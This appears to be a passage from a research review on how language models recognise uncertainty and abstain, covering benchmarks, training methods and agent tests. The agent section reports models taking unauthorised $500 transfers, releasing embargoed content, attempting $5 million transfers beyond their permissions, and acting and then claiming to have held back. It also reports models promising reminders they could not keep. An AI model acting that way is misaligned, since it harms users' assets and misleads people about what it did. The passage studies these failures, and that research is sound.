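Asking a model about the question in a separate prompt is a simpler way to measure recognition. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" (three different actresses have played her in three films). Ten models answered the questions and separately judged whether each one was ambiguous. The models are now old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

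GPT-4.1 judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9%. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but rarely reveal it.

The recognition was weak, however. GPT-4.1 also called 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous, only 24 percentage points less than for the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well, and for Qwen2.5-14B the difference was under 2 points. People tend to err in the other direction on a related task. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), people distinguished answerable from unanswerable tasks well above chance but were more accurate on the answerable ones.

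Acting on such a judgement would not have helped users much. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have interrupted users on about half of the clear questions. A model can also respond well to ambiguity without asking for clarification. A reply that names the actress in each of the three films may be more useful, but Su and Cardie score it as a plain answer.

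Su and Cardie's results with retrieved text are better evidence of a gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it. When they added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, most models became better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones but less likely to ask for clarification. Clarifying questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4% of ambiguous questions for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Su and Cardie argue that the passages did little for recognition, because many models flagged fewer of the ambiguous questions, but most models also flagged far fewer of the clear ones. With the passages, GPT-4o flagged 62.4% of ambiguous questions instead of 80.3%, and 35.8% of clear questions instead of 61.9%. The difference between the two rates grew from 18 to 27 points, and it grew in nine of the ten models. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the dataset's definition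 of a clear question depends on those passages.

### Removing the correct option

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 of 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They told five models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option on 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the altered questions. The rates were almost the same on a set of African medical exam questions.

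The models could abstain, but the instruction to choose "the best answer" encourages picking the best available option even when none is ideal, as exam candidates learn to do. With the ideal treatment removed, the second-best may still be defensible. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, suggests that having few possible answers discourages abstention because guessing seems to carry little risk.

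The results of safety prompting partly support this objection. When Handler and colleagues added an instruction encouraging the models to abstain when uncertain, the average rate of choosing an option fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 changed most, from 75% to 29%, but it also became less accurate on the intact questions. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on average. Some of the original failures therefore probably came from how the models interpreted the task, but even with this instruction, the models chose a wrong option about half the time.

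The experiment doesn't show that the models recognised the missing answer, since Handler and colleagues never asked them separately whether any option was right. A high abstention rate would not have shown it either. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight newer models 194 questions about findings from Arctic research, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. The first column of figures below is approximate and derived from the published totals.

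| Model | Chose the right answer when present | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with the right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
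| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions when the right answer was removed, but it also abstained on 63.0% when the right answer was there. Across the eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

A small rise doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored what it recognised. The models didn't have the source papers, and a model that doesn't know a finding can't tell that it is missing from the list. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which chose the right answer about 58% of the time when it was listed, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When that answer was removed, the model almost always chose another. It may have been picking whichever option looked most plausible,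 which would often lead it to the right answer but give it no reason to abstain when that answer was missing. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the labels may be wrong.

Handler and colleagues avoid the problems of multiple choice by using open-ended tests. Across 861 realistic health conversations, models gave advice in 21% to 45% of cases when they should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty or sent the patient for care. The rate was 73% to 96% when context was missing but nothing sounded dangerous, and 5% to 36% when the case was urgent. The models seem to respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information.

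Some of this scoring is harsh. When a patient with recurring hand tremors gave almost no details, Grok 3 listed many possible causes and gave some interim advice before recommending follow-up care. That response met few of the physicians' criteria, though many patients would find it useful.

The clearest failure came from a set of 191 queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and other classic signs of appendicitis, and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. When they did, the recognition and the mistake appeared in the same response, so neither the answer format nor a leading question can explain the mistake.

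### Market data and unpredictable prices

Short-term stock movements leave less room for argument about what a model recognised than ambiguous questions or medical exams do, because almost nobody can predict them. Aggarwal asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. The models could forecast, decline or search the web, but were told in the prompt that a search couldn't return future events. Each of the 40 cases came with different amounts of data.

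| Data shown with the question | Share of responses that committed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of prices and technical indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

Commitment also rose with more data when Aggarwal asked about cryptocurrency and sport, reaching 34.7% and 36.8%. The models could read these panels, since they made one error in 859 answers when Aggarwal asked questions that the data settled, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6.

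Even with a full panel of data, the stock forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% every time. The stated probabilities were on average 4.7 percentage points from 50% with no data and only 7.7 points with the full panel, so anyone who checked only the probabilities would have missed most of the change in behaviour.

A separate experiment with 24 events tested whether the data had to be true. Models committed 37.6% of the time with real figures and 36.8% when Aggarwal replaced every figure with values from another date, adjusted to be consistent with each other. The rate was 24.5% with a much shorter panel of real figures, which Aggarwal describes as no panel, although it included the price, its seven-day change and two indicators. The rise of 12 to 13 points is therefore the effect of a longer panel rather than of the presence of a panel.

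The experiment shows that plausible false data can push a model into a forecast as easily as true data can. Aggarwal concludes that models respond to the authority of the presentation and not to the information, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The models had no way to detect the invented figures, so a model that read them carefully and believed them would commit to a forecast just as often as with real ones. The panel for the wrong company looked equally professional, yet commitment fell to 3.5%, so the models did take account of what the panel was about.

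The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. In the 24-event experiment, both OpenAI models and Google's Gemma committed at least 88% of the time, whatever data they were given. DeepSeek V3.2 and two Grok models never committed. Qwen3.7-plus never did either, but three-quarters of its responses were unreadable. Most of the change between the short and full panels of real data came from three Claude models. Commitment rose from 4.2% to 62.5% in Claude Sonnet 5, from zero to 45.8% in Claude Haiku 4.5, and from zero to 12.5% in Claude Opus 4.8.

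Those rates are not stable traits of the models. On the separate questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Haiku 4.5 committed on none and Opus 4.8 on 86.1%. Aggarwal warns against treating the pooled figures as describing leading models in general, and notes that the equivalence between real and altered indicators holds less firmly among the seven models whose decisions varied. In pilot runs, the effect also shrank when the prompt mentioned that 50% meant a coin flip or offered an explicit "unknowable" option, so Aggarwal left such wording out. The 54.0% rate therefore applies to one prompt that gave models little help, and a developer could lower it by changing a few words.

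### Asking for the judgement first

Aggarwal also had the models classify each stock question before deciding what to do. With the full panel, they classified 90% of the questions as impossible to resolve. Across the no-data and full-panel conditions, they classified a question as impossible 910 times and committed in only 4 of those cases (0.4%). Commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, which implies that the models committed on nearly all of the few questions they had not classified as impossible. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced commitment only to 47.6%, so the added text alone does not explain the drop.

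Writing down that nobody can know the answer may help a language model abstain, because the written judgement becomes part of the input to its decision. Without it, the model has to reach the judgement and act on it in the same computation, where the components that favour abstaining act late and are often too weak to change the outcome.

As in the maze experiment, the request may have created the judgement. A model that has just called a question impossible to resolve may also decline to stay consistent, especially when the option to decline is worded almost the same way. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the model's verdict with the opposite one before it acts and checking whether its decision changes. But for a developer who only wants the system to stop, it makes little difference whether the judgement existed before the request.

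Gu and colleagues found a similar effect with a prompt that told models to check first whether they had all the necessary information. The DeepSeek model identified missing information on 56.5% of the questions, up from 45.3%, and abstained on 52.7%, up from 18.6%. Most of the increase in abstention came from the model acting on what it recognised, since it abstained 93% of the time after identifying a problem, up from 41%. At that rate, abstention would have risen to about 42% even if recognition had not improved. Qwen3-30B changed in much the same way. But the prompt also told the models to state explicitly that information was missing, so the improvement can't be attributed to the order of the steps alone.

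Accuracy on well-specified questions fell modestly, by 2.7 percentage points in the DeepSeek model and 3.5 in Qwen3-30B. Aggarwal found no measurable drop, but the answerable questions in those experiments only required reading a figure from the panel and were easy to tell apart from forecasts.

The drawback can be much greater when the cases are harder to distinguish. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with an unstated requirement. In a well-known example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and most leading models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Li and colleagues paired each question with a version in which the requirement no longer applied, and tried prompts that made ten models list preconditions or break the goal into steps before answering.

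On average, those prompts raised accuracy on the original questions by about 4 percentage points, but the published averages imply that they also lowered accuracy on the paired versions by about 40 points. The models mentioned the requirement more often and then followed it whether or not it applied, so their written judgement affected their answers but was often wrong.

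## Whether abstention training builds a gate

Developers can also train a model to abstain, but most of its training pushes it toward answering. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to how developers score models.

### Why guessing pays

A model is first trained to predict the next word in a body of text, and this stage already makes some false answers likely. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if the training text states it. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

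Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring doesn't reward it for doing so. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, which is never less than the 0 points for abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

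Ranking by accuracy puts OpenAI's o4-mini above its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, even though o4-mini gave far more wrong answers. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest.

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* and an abstention scores 0, then by Chow's rule answering pays only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a confidence of *t*, the scorer therefore sets

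*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. At 75% confidence, the expected gain of 0.75 and the expected loss of 0.25 × 3 cancel out. At 80% answering averages +0.2 points, and at 70% it averages −0.2. (The paper's 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would actually set the threshold at two-thirds.)

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score about −46 points per 100 questions and o4-mini about −210. Both are worse than the zero a model would get by never answering, though neither model's prompt mentioned the penalty. Kalai and colleagues also tested four other models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. These models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still answered far too often and scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

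Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores shape models because developers use them to choose data and methods. They didn't train any models to test this. Other parts of training may have the same effect, since human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

### From fixed labels to rewards

R-Tuning (2024), an early method for training abstention, starts from which questions the model answers correctly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of it to compare with their own method. They asked a model each training question 256 times. If it never gave the right answer, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on the resulting data.

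The labels depend on the model, as they should when the limit is one of competence. But a question keeps its ordinary answer if the model answers correctly even once in 256 tries, so the training also teaches the model to answer questions it nearly always gets wrong. The labels also stay fixed while the model changes.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right.

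If a group of four replies contains one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, the average reward is −0.25, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one wrong one and an abstention, the average is +0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. Training favours abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. This training needs no labels for what the model knows, and the comparison adjusts as the model learns.

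Wei and colleagues also trained a version with only two rewards, +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B without search results, averaged over four sets of factual questions. Training used only one of the four sets. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
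|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 24.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 36.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |

The two reinforcement-learning rows provide the direct test that Kalai and colleagues' argument lacked. The model and algorithm were the same in both, and the model stopped abstaining when abstention scored no better than a wrong answer.

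R-Tuning and the three-reward version abstained about equally often, but on different questions. R-Tuning's answers were right no more often than the untrained model's. It was still somewhat selective, because fine-tuning on correct answers alone made the model much less accurate, and R-Tuning recovered that loss. The three-reward version withheld mostly wrong answers and lost only about one percentage point of right ones.

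If training builds a gate, changing the reward for abstaining should move its threshold. With a reward of *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + *r*)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Wei and colleagues trained a model with each of these rewards, this time with search results, and it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, respectively.

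Between the 50% and 75% thresholds, the model's right answers fell by 6.1 points and its wrong answers by 3.6, so about 63% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. A good gate should produce a share between 50% and 75% here, because the answers it gives up in this range have that chance of being right. Between the 25% and 50% thresholds, the share was only 13%, below the expected 25% to 50%. The shares are rough because each threshold had a separate training run, but the model seems to drop its more doubtful answers first. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

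### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models abstain less than the ordinary models they come from. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small models before and after reinforcement learning on competition maths. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Refusals also fell substantially in the other three models.

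The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered versions that had no answer, mostly because of missing or contradictory information. After this training, the same model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. On SelfAware, the set of factual questions that Wagner used, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 99%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 0%.

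In this training, a right answer to an answerable problem earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. On an unanswerable problem, only a refusal earned 1. Let *u* be the model's estimated probability that a problem is unanswerable, and *p* its probability of solving the problem if it has an answer. The expected reward is then *u* for refusing and (1 − *u*)*p* for answering. If the model is certain that a problem has an answer, guessing maximizes its expected reward even when *p* is 1%. The training therefore rewards a gate for missing information, but it still rewards guessing on hard problems.

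The formula also predicts over-refusal. If half of the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, *u* is 0.5. The average reward for refusing is then 0.5, and answering can't average more than that even if the model solves every answerable problem. With 10% unanswerable, the model should refuse only when its chance of solving the problem, if it is answerable, is below about 11%. Accuracy on answerable problems did fall in several models when half the problems were unanswerable, including from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama 3.1 8B.

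Some of the labels were also wrong. Another language model had written the alterations, and two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% correct. Training on the incorrect ones could reward a model for refusing a problem that still had an answer.

The SelfAware test included only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that refused everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. The result therefore can't support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge and weren't using surface cues.

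### Training the stated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trains the signal instead of the decision. In this method, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a model answers a question and then states its probability *q* of being right. Its reward is

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 or 0 and the squared term is the Brier score. With *q* at 80%, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

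If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to report is *q* = *p*, which earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties would remove this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest report on an answer with an even chance of being right averages 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

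Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR, with accuracy of 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On six other datasets, calibration error was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after the ordinary kind and 0.21 after RLCR.

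The improvement in ranking was less clear. On the training task, RLCR's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69. The ordinarily trained model's answer-token probabilities reached 0.72, so that model already had a usable signal there. On the other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence did better, at 0.68 against 0.60.

RLCR doesn't build a gate, because its reward still favors guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" with 0% confidence would earn 0. A gate requires a separate rule that withholds answers below a chosen confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and calibration, and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. Kalai and colleagues note that a well-calibrated model can be wrong every time, provided it always reports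 0% confidence.

### Fine-tuning on dice and coins

After finding that market data led models to make forecasts they had good reason to decline, Aggarwal tried to train the behaviour away. Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 540 synthetic cases with written reasoning. Most were about dice, coins, jars and timers, and none were about shares, cryptocurrency or weather. Half of the unpredictable cases included a detailed but useless panel of data. Aggarwal paired these with cases where the panel did determine the answer, so that the model could not succeed by declining whenever a panel appeared.

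On the original 40 stock cases, the trained model never committed, however much data it was given. The 12 larger models had committed 54.0% of the time with the full panel. Zero out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. When the trained model was given only two prices, 27 of its 40 responses were requests for a web search, although no search could return a future price. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced this to one case.

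The result carried over to cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Aggarwal's combined score, the difference between the two rates of declining, ranged across six independent runs from 0.62 to 1.00 on cryptocurrency, 0.83 to 1.00 on sport and 0.75 to 1.00 on weather. Sport was partly familiar because 24 training cases used a similar template, but runs trained without those cases still scored 0.83 to 1.00 on it.

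A model could also score perfectly on these sets by declining every question that contains "will", so Aggarwal added a set of synthetic questions. The trained model declined none of the 48 answerable questions about the future and all 54 unanswerable ones about the present, so it was not relying on tense or the word "will". The unanswerable questions often contained words such as "fair" or "hidden", which could have helped the model, but the data panels in the other three sets had no such words.

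The gate was much less reliable when the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability. The first run's scores fell to 0.54 on cryptocurrency, 0.04 on sport and −0.08 on weather. One other run stayed at 0.83 or above on all three, and another scored zero on all three. Accuracy on answerable questions was at least 88.9% when the prompt asked for reasoning first, but fell to between 46.3% and 77.8% when it didn't.

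When the seven models trained on all 540 cases failed, they mostly asked for a pointless search rather than making a forecast. They made forecasts on at most 16.7% of unanswerable cryptocurrency questions and at most 4.2% of those on sport and weather. But one run trained without the sport cases made a forecast on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions, and its probabilities averaged 18.5 percentage points away from 50%.

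Aggarwal argues that the gate works when the response format leaves room to reason. The model gave reasoning in all 528 responses where the format had a place for it, and in none of the 288 where it didn't. The drop in accuracy on easy questions supports this explanation. However, the prompt for the original stock cases asks for one sentence of reasoning after the decision, too late to influence it. An unfamiliar layout may therefore be part of the problem. The questions also differed between the tests, as Aggarwal acknowledges.

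### Uncertainty, topic or style

A model that abstains more after training may have learned to act on its own uncertainty, to avoid certain topics, or to refuse more often in general. These can look the same on questions like those used in training but lead to different behaviour on other questions.

| What the model learned | Questions on a new topic | Answerable questions matched to unanswerable ones | Questions it can answer but another model can't |
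|---|---|---|---|
| To act on its own uncertainty | Declines the ones it would get wrong | Answers | Answers |
| To avoid a topic | Rarely declines | Declines | Depends only on the topic |
| To refuse in general | Declines most | Declines | Declines most |

Successful abstention on a new topic does not by itself show that training built a gate, because a general habit of refusing also carries over very well. R-Tuning probably teaches such a habit. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with it on factual questions abstained on 91.3% of grade-school maths problems, although the model without this training solved 83.0% of them.

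The R-Tuned model may instead have refused those problems because it could no longer solve them. Fine-tuning on short factual answers, with no refusals in the data, also cut accuracy on the maths problems to 16.3%, probably because the model stopped writing out its working. The three-reward model abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%, so it had not learned to refuse in general.

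Aggarwal's model passed the test of matched answerable questions when it was allowed to reason. But nobody can predict a fair coin, so the correct labels would have been the same for any model. The model could learn from them to judge a kind of question, but not much about its own competence. Its stated confidence was also a poor guide to that competence. The training answers used only two probabilities, 90% and 10%. When answering without reasoning, the trained models averaged 84.0% confidence on answerable questions but got 57.2% right.

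Training with another model's labels would test self-knowledge more directly. Researchers could train two copies of model A, one with labels for which questions A answers correctly and the other with labels for which questions model B answers correctly. They could then test both copies on new questions that only one of the two original models can answer. If both copies attempt A's questions more often than B's by the same margin, the labels made no difference. If the first copy attempts more of A's questions and the second attempts more of B's, each has learned which kinds of questions the labelled model tends to get right, and the abstention doesn't depend on A's own uncertainty. If the first copy attempts more of A's questions and the second attempts both sets equally often, that would be evidence that A's labels taught the first copy to use its own uncertainty.

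The closest evidence comes from a variant of TruthRL. Wei and colleagues gave abstention a reward of +1 on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the fixed labels became outdated as the model learned, which would mean that the higher-scoring version's abstentions tracked its current knowledge. But the variant also changed the incentive to abstain, which may explain the drop instead. Updating the labels may also have little effect, because the predictions Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make reflected each model's own knowledge only slightly.

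### The cost in unnecessary refusals

Training that reduces wrong answers usually loses some right ones too, and the number lost varies greatly between methods. Before Wei and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 22.7% of the factual questions right and 61.4% wrong when answering without search results. R-Tuning cut wrong answers to 11.3% and right ones to 9.8%, while the three-reward version cut them to 12.9% and 18.6%. R-Tuning is therefore an improvement on the original model only if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For the three-reward version, that threshold is about a twelfth.

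The loss on hard questions can be larger than the average loss. On the hardest of the four sets, where answers require several steps, the three-reward version cut the share of right answers from 7.9% to 3.6%. Shi and colleagues reported proportionally smaller losses from adding 10% unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems.

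Aggarwal's models declined no answerable questions in the three new domains when the prompt asked for reasoning first. In the format without reasoning, the model in one run declined 45.8% of the answerable weather questions, which a developer who tested only the reasoning format would have missed.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal components. It reduced unnecessary refusals without retraining or otherwise changing the model, and it also worked on benchmarks absent from its training and in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

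## Agents that continue past the limits of their competence

An agent decides whether to commit or abstain many times during a task, and its information can change between decisions. The travel assistant found that no suitable seat was available only after it had cancelled the original flight, which an apology could not undo.

Long tasks also weaken any gate that checks only one step at a time. Suppose an agent stops whenever its chance of getting the next step right is below 95%, and its chance is 97% on each of a task's 25 steps. The agent never stops, but if errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.97²⁵, or about 47%. A good gate therefore has to cover the whole task, and it matters most just before the first irreversible action.

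### Paired tasks for agents

*AGENTABSTAIN*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that includes the cancelled flight, tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair consists of a task the agent should complete and a version in which one change to the request, the tools or the data means it should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

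The pairs cover eight scenarios. In five, the agent can detect the problem before using any tool: a detail is missing, the instruction is ambiguous, the constraints conflict, the stakes are too high, or the available tools can't do the job. The other three are runtime scenarios, where the problem appears only as the agent works: a tool fails, two sources disagree, or a new risk emerges.

Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. The models passed 45.7% of pairs on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. Across all models, agents completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but abstained on only 59.1% of those where they should have abstained. Gemini had a completion rate of 90.5% and an abstention rate of 65.4%. Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained more reliably than it acted, with a completion rate of 76.5% and an abstention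 rate of 79.0%.

Whether a model completed one version of a task barely predicted whether it would abstain on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. If the two were independent, the average pass rate would be about 0.806 × 0.591, or 47.6%, which is close to the actual figure. Newer models were not always better at abstaining. Successive Claude and Gemini models gained 13 and 22 percentage points, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

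By Chow's rule, an agent should need more confidence to take an action that can't be undone than to write a report. The agents showed little sign of this. When they should have abstained, they refused or asked in 63.0% of the tasks that would have changed something and 62.0% of those that only called for a report. The two groups contained different tasks, though, so the agents could have been more cautious about making changes without it showing in these rates, if the problems in those tasks were less obvious.

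### Acting after the warning has appeared

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs where the agent should have abstained by what it did and what it told the user.

| Outcome | Took the critical action | Told the user it was refusing, or asked | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | No | Yes | 59.9% |
| Implicit abstention | No | No | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

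About half the tasks were purely informational, so they had no critical action to withhold and their scores depended only on the reply.

In post-hoc abstention, the agent acts and then claims to have held back. This is the rarest outcome and the most dangerous, because a user who reads only the reply has no reason to check for damage. It happened 115 times, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it in roughly one in ten of the runs where they should have withheld an action.

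In 74% of the failures in the runtime scenarios, the agent continued after a tool result showing the problem was already in its context. Missing information therefore doesn't explain most of these failures, though some of these agents may never have registered the problem. In the remaining 26%, the agent hadn't yet come across the problem.

Some transcripts are less ambiguous. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised $500 transfers. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Several of these actions also exceeded the agent's permissions.

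The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results predate GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. In a related test that included a more recent model, *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave models requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" when they could not act after the conversation ended. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters promised to do the task, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

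This is encouraging, but GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own, and the comparison included no older model of similar size. The results therefore can't show how much leading models have improved since GPT-5.5. When the models did have a tool for setting reminders, all five, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool.

### Whether a model knows it needs a tool

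Deciding whether to use a calculator or search engine is a simpler version of the same problem, because a model that can't answer reliably by itself should get help. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models answer every question ten times without tools. If a model got any of the ten answers wrong, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question.

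They then offered the tools and recorded whether the model used them. Its choice disagreed with the label on 26.5% to 54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of 817 factual questions. These rates count both missing and needless calls. Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on arithmetic was 41.7%, but nearly all of it came from using a calculator on problems it could already solve, which does little harm.

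Answering unaided when a tool was necessary is the more serious error. Based on the published counts, the models did this on 24% to 75% of the arithmetic problems that required a tool and 57% to 74% of the factual questions that did. Some of these answers would have been right, because a problem counts as requiring a tool even if the model solves it unaided nine times in ten.

To find where the decision went wrong, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it needed a tool. They treated the probe's output as what the model had detected. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the model's action was wrong, so they conclude that models usually detect when they need a tool but fail to act accordingly.

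On new questions, they then forced two of the models to call a tool when the probe indicated they needed one, and to answer directly otherwise. Mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Taking away Qwen3-8B's calculator would have achieved most of its improvement, because it needed the calculator on only about 14% of the problems. Removing the tool would not have helped Llama, which needed one on 41% of the problems, so the probe clearly added useful information there.

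The activations can contain useful information without the model recognising its limits. Long sums and large numbers make arithmetic harder, and a probe could detect these whether or not the model treated them as a reason to get help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about this probe is only correlational. They trained a second probe to predict whether the model would call a tool, and could change that decision by steering along the probe's direction. This shows control over the action but doesn't establish what the model recognised.

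They also asked the models directly whether they needed a tool. Llama 3.1 8B said no before all 817 factual questions, and then never used one. Its actions matched its answers, but the answers didn't help identify which questions needed a tool.

### Reasoning and the use of tools

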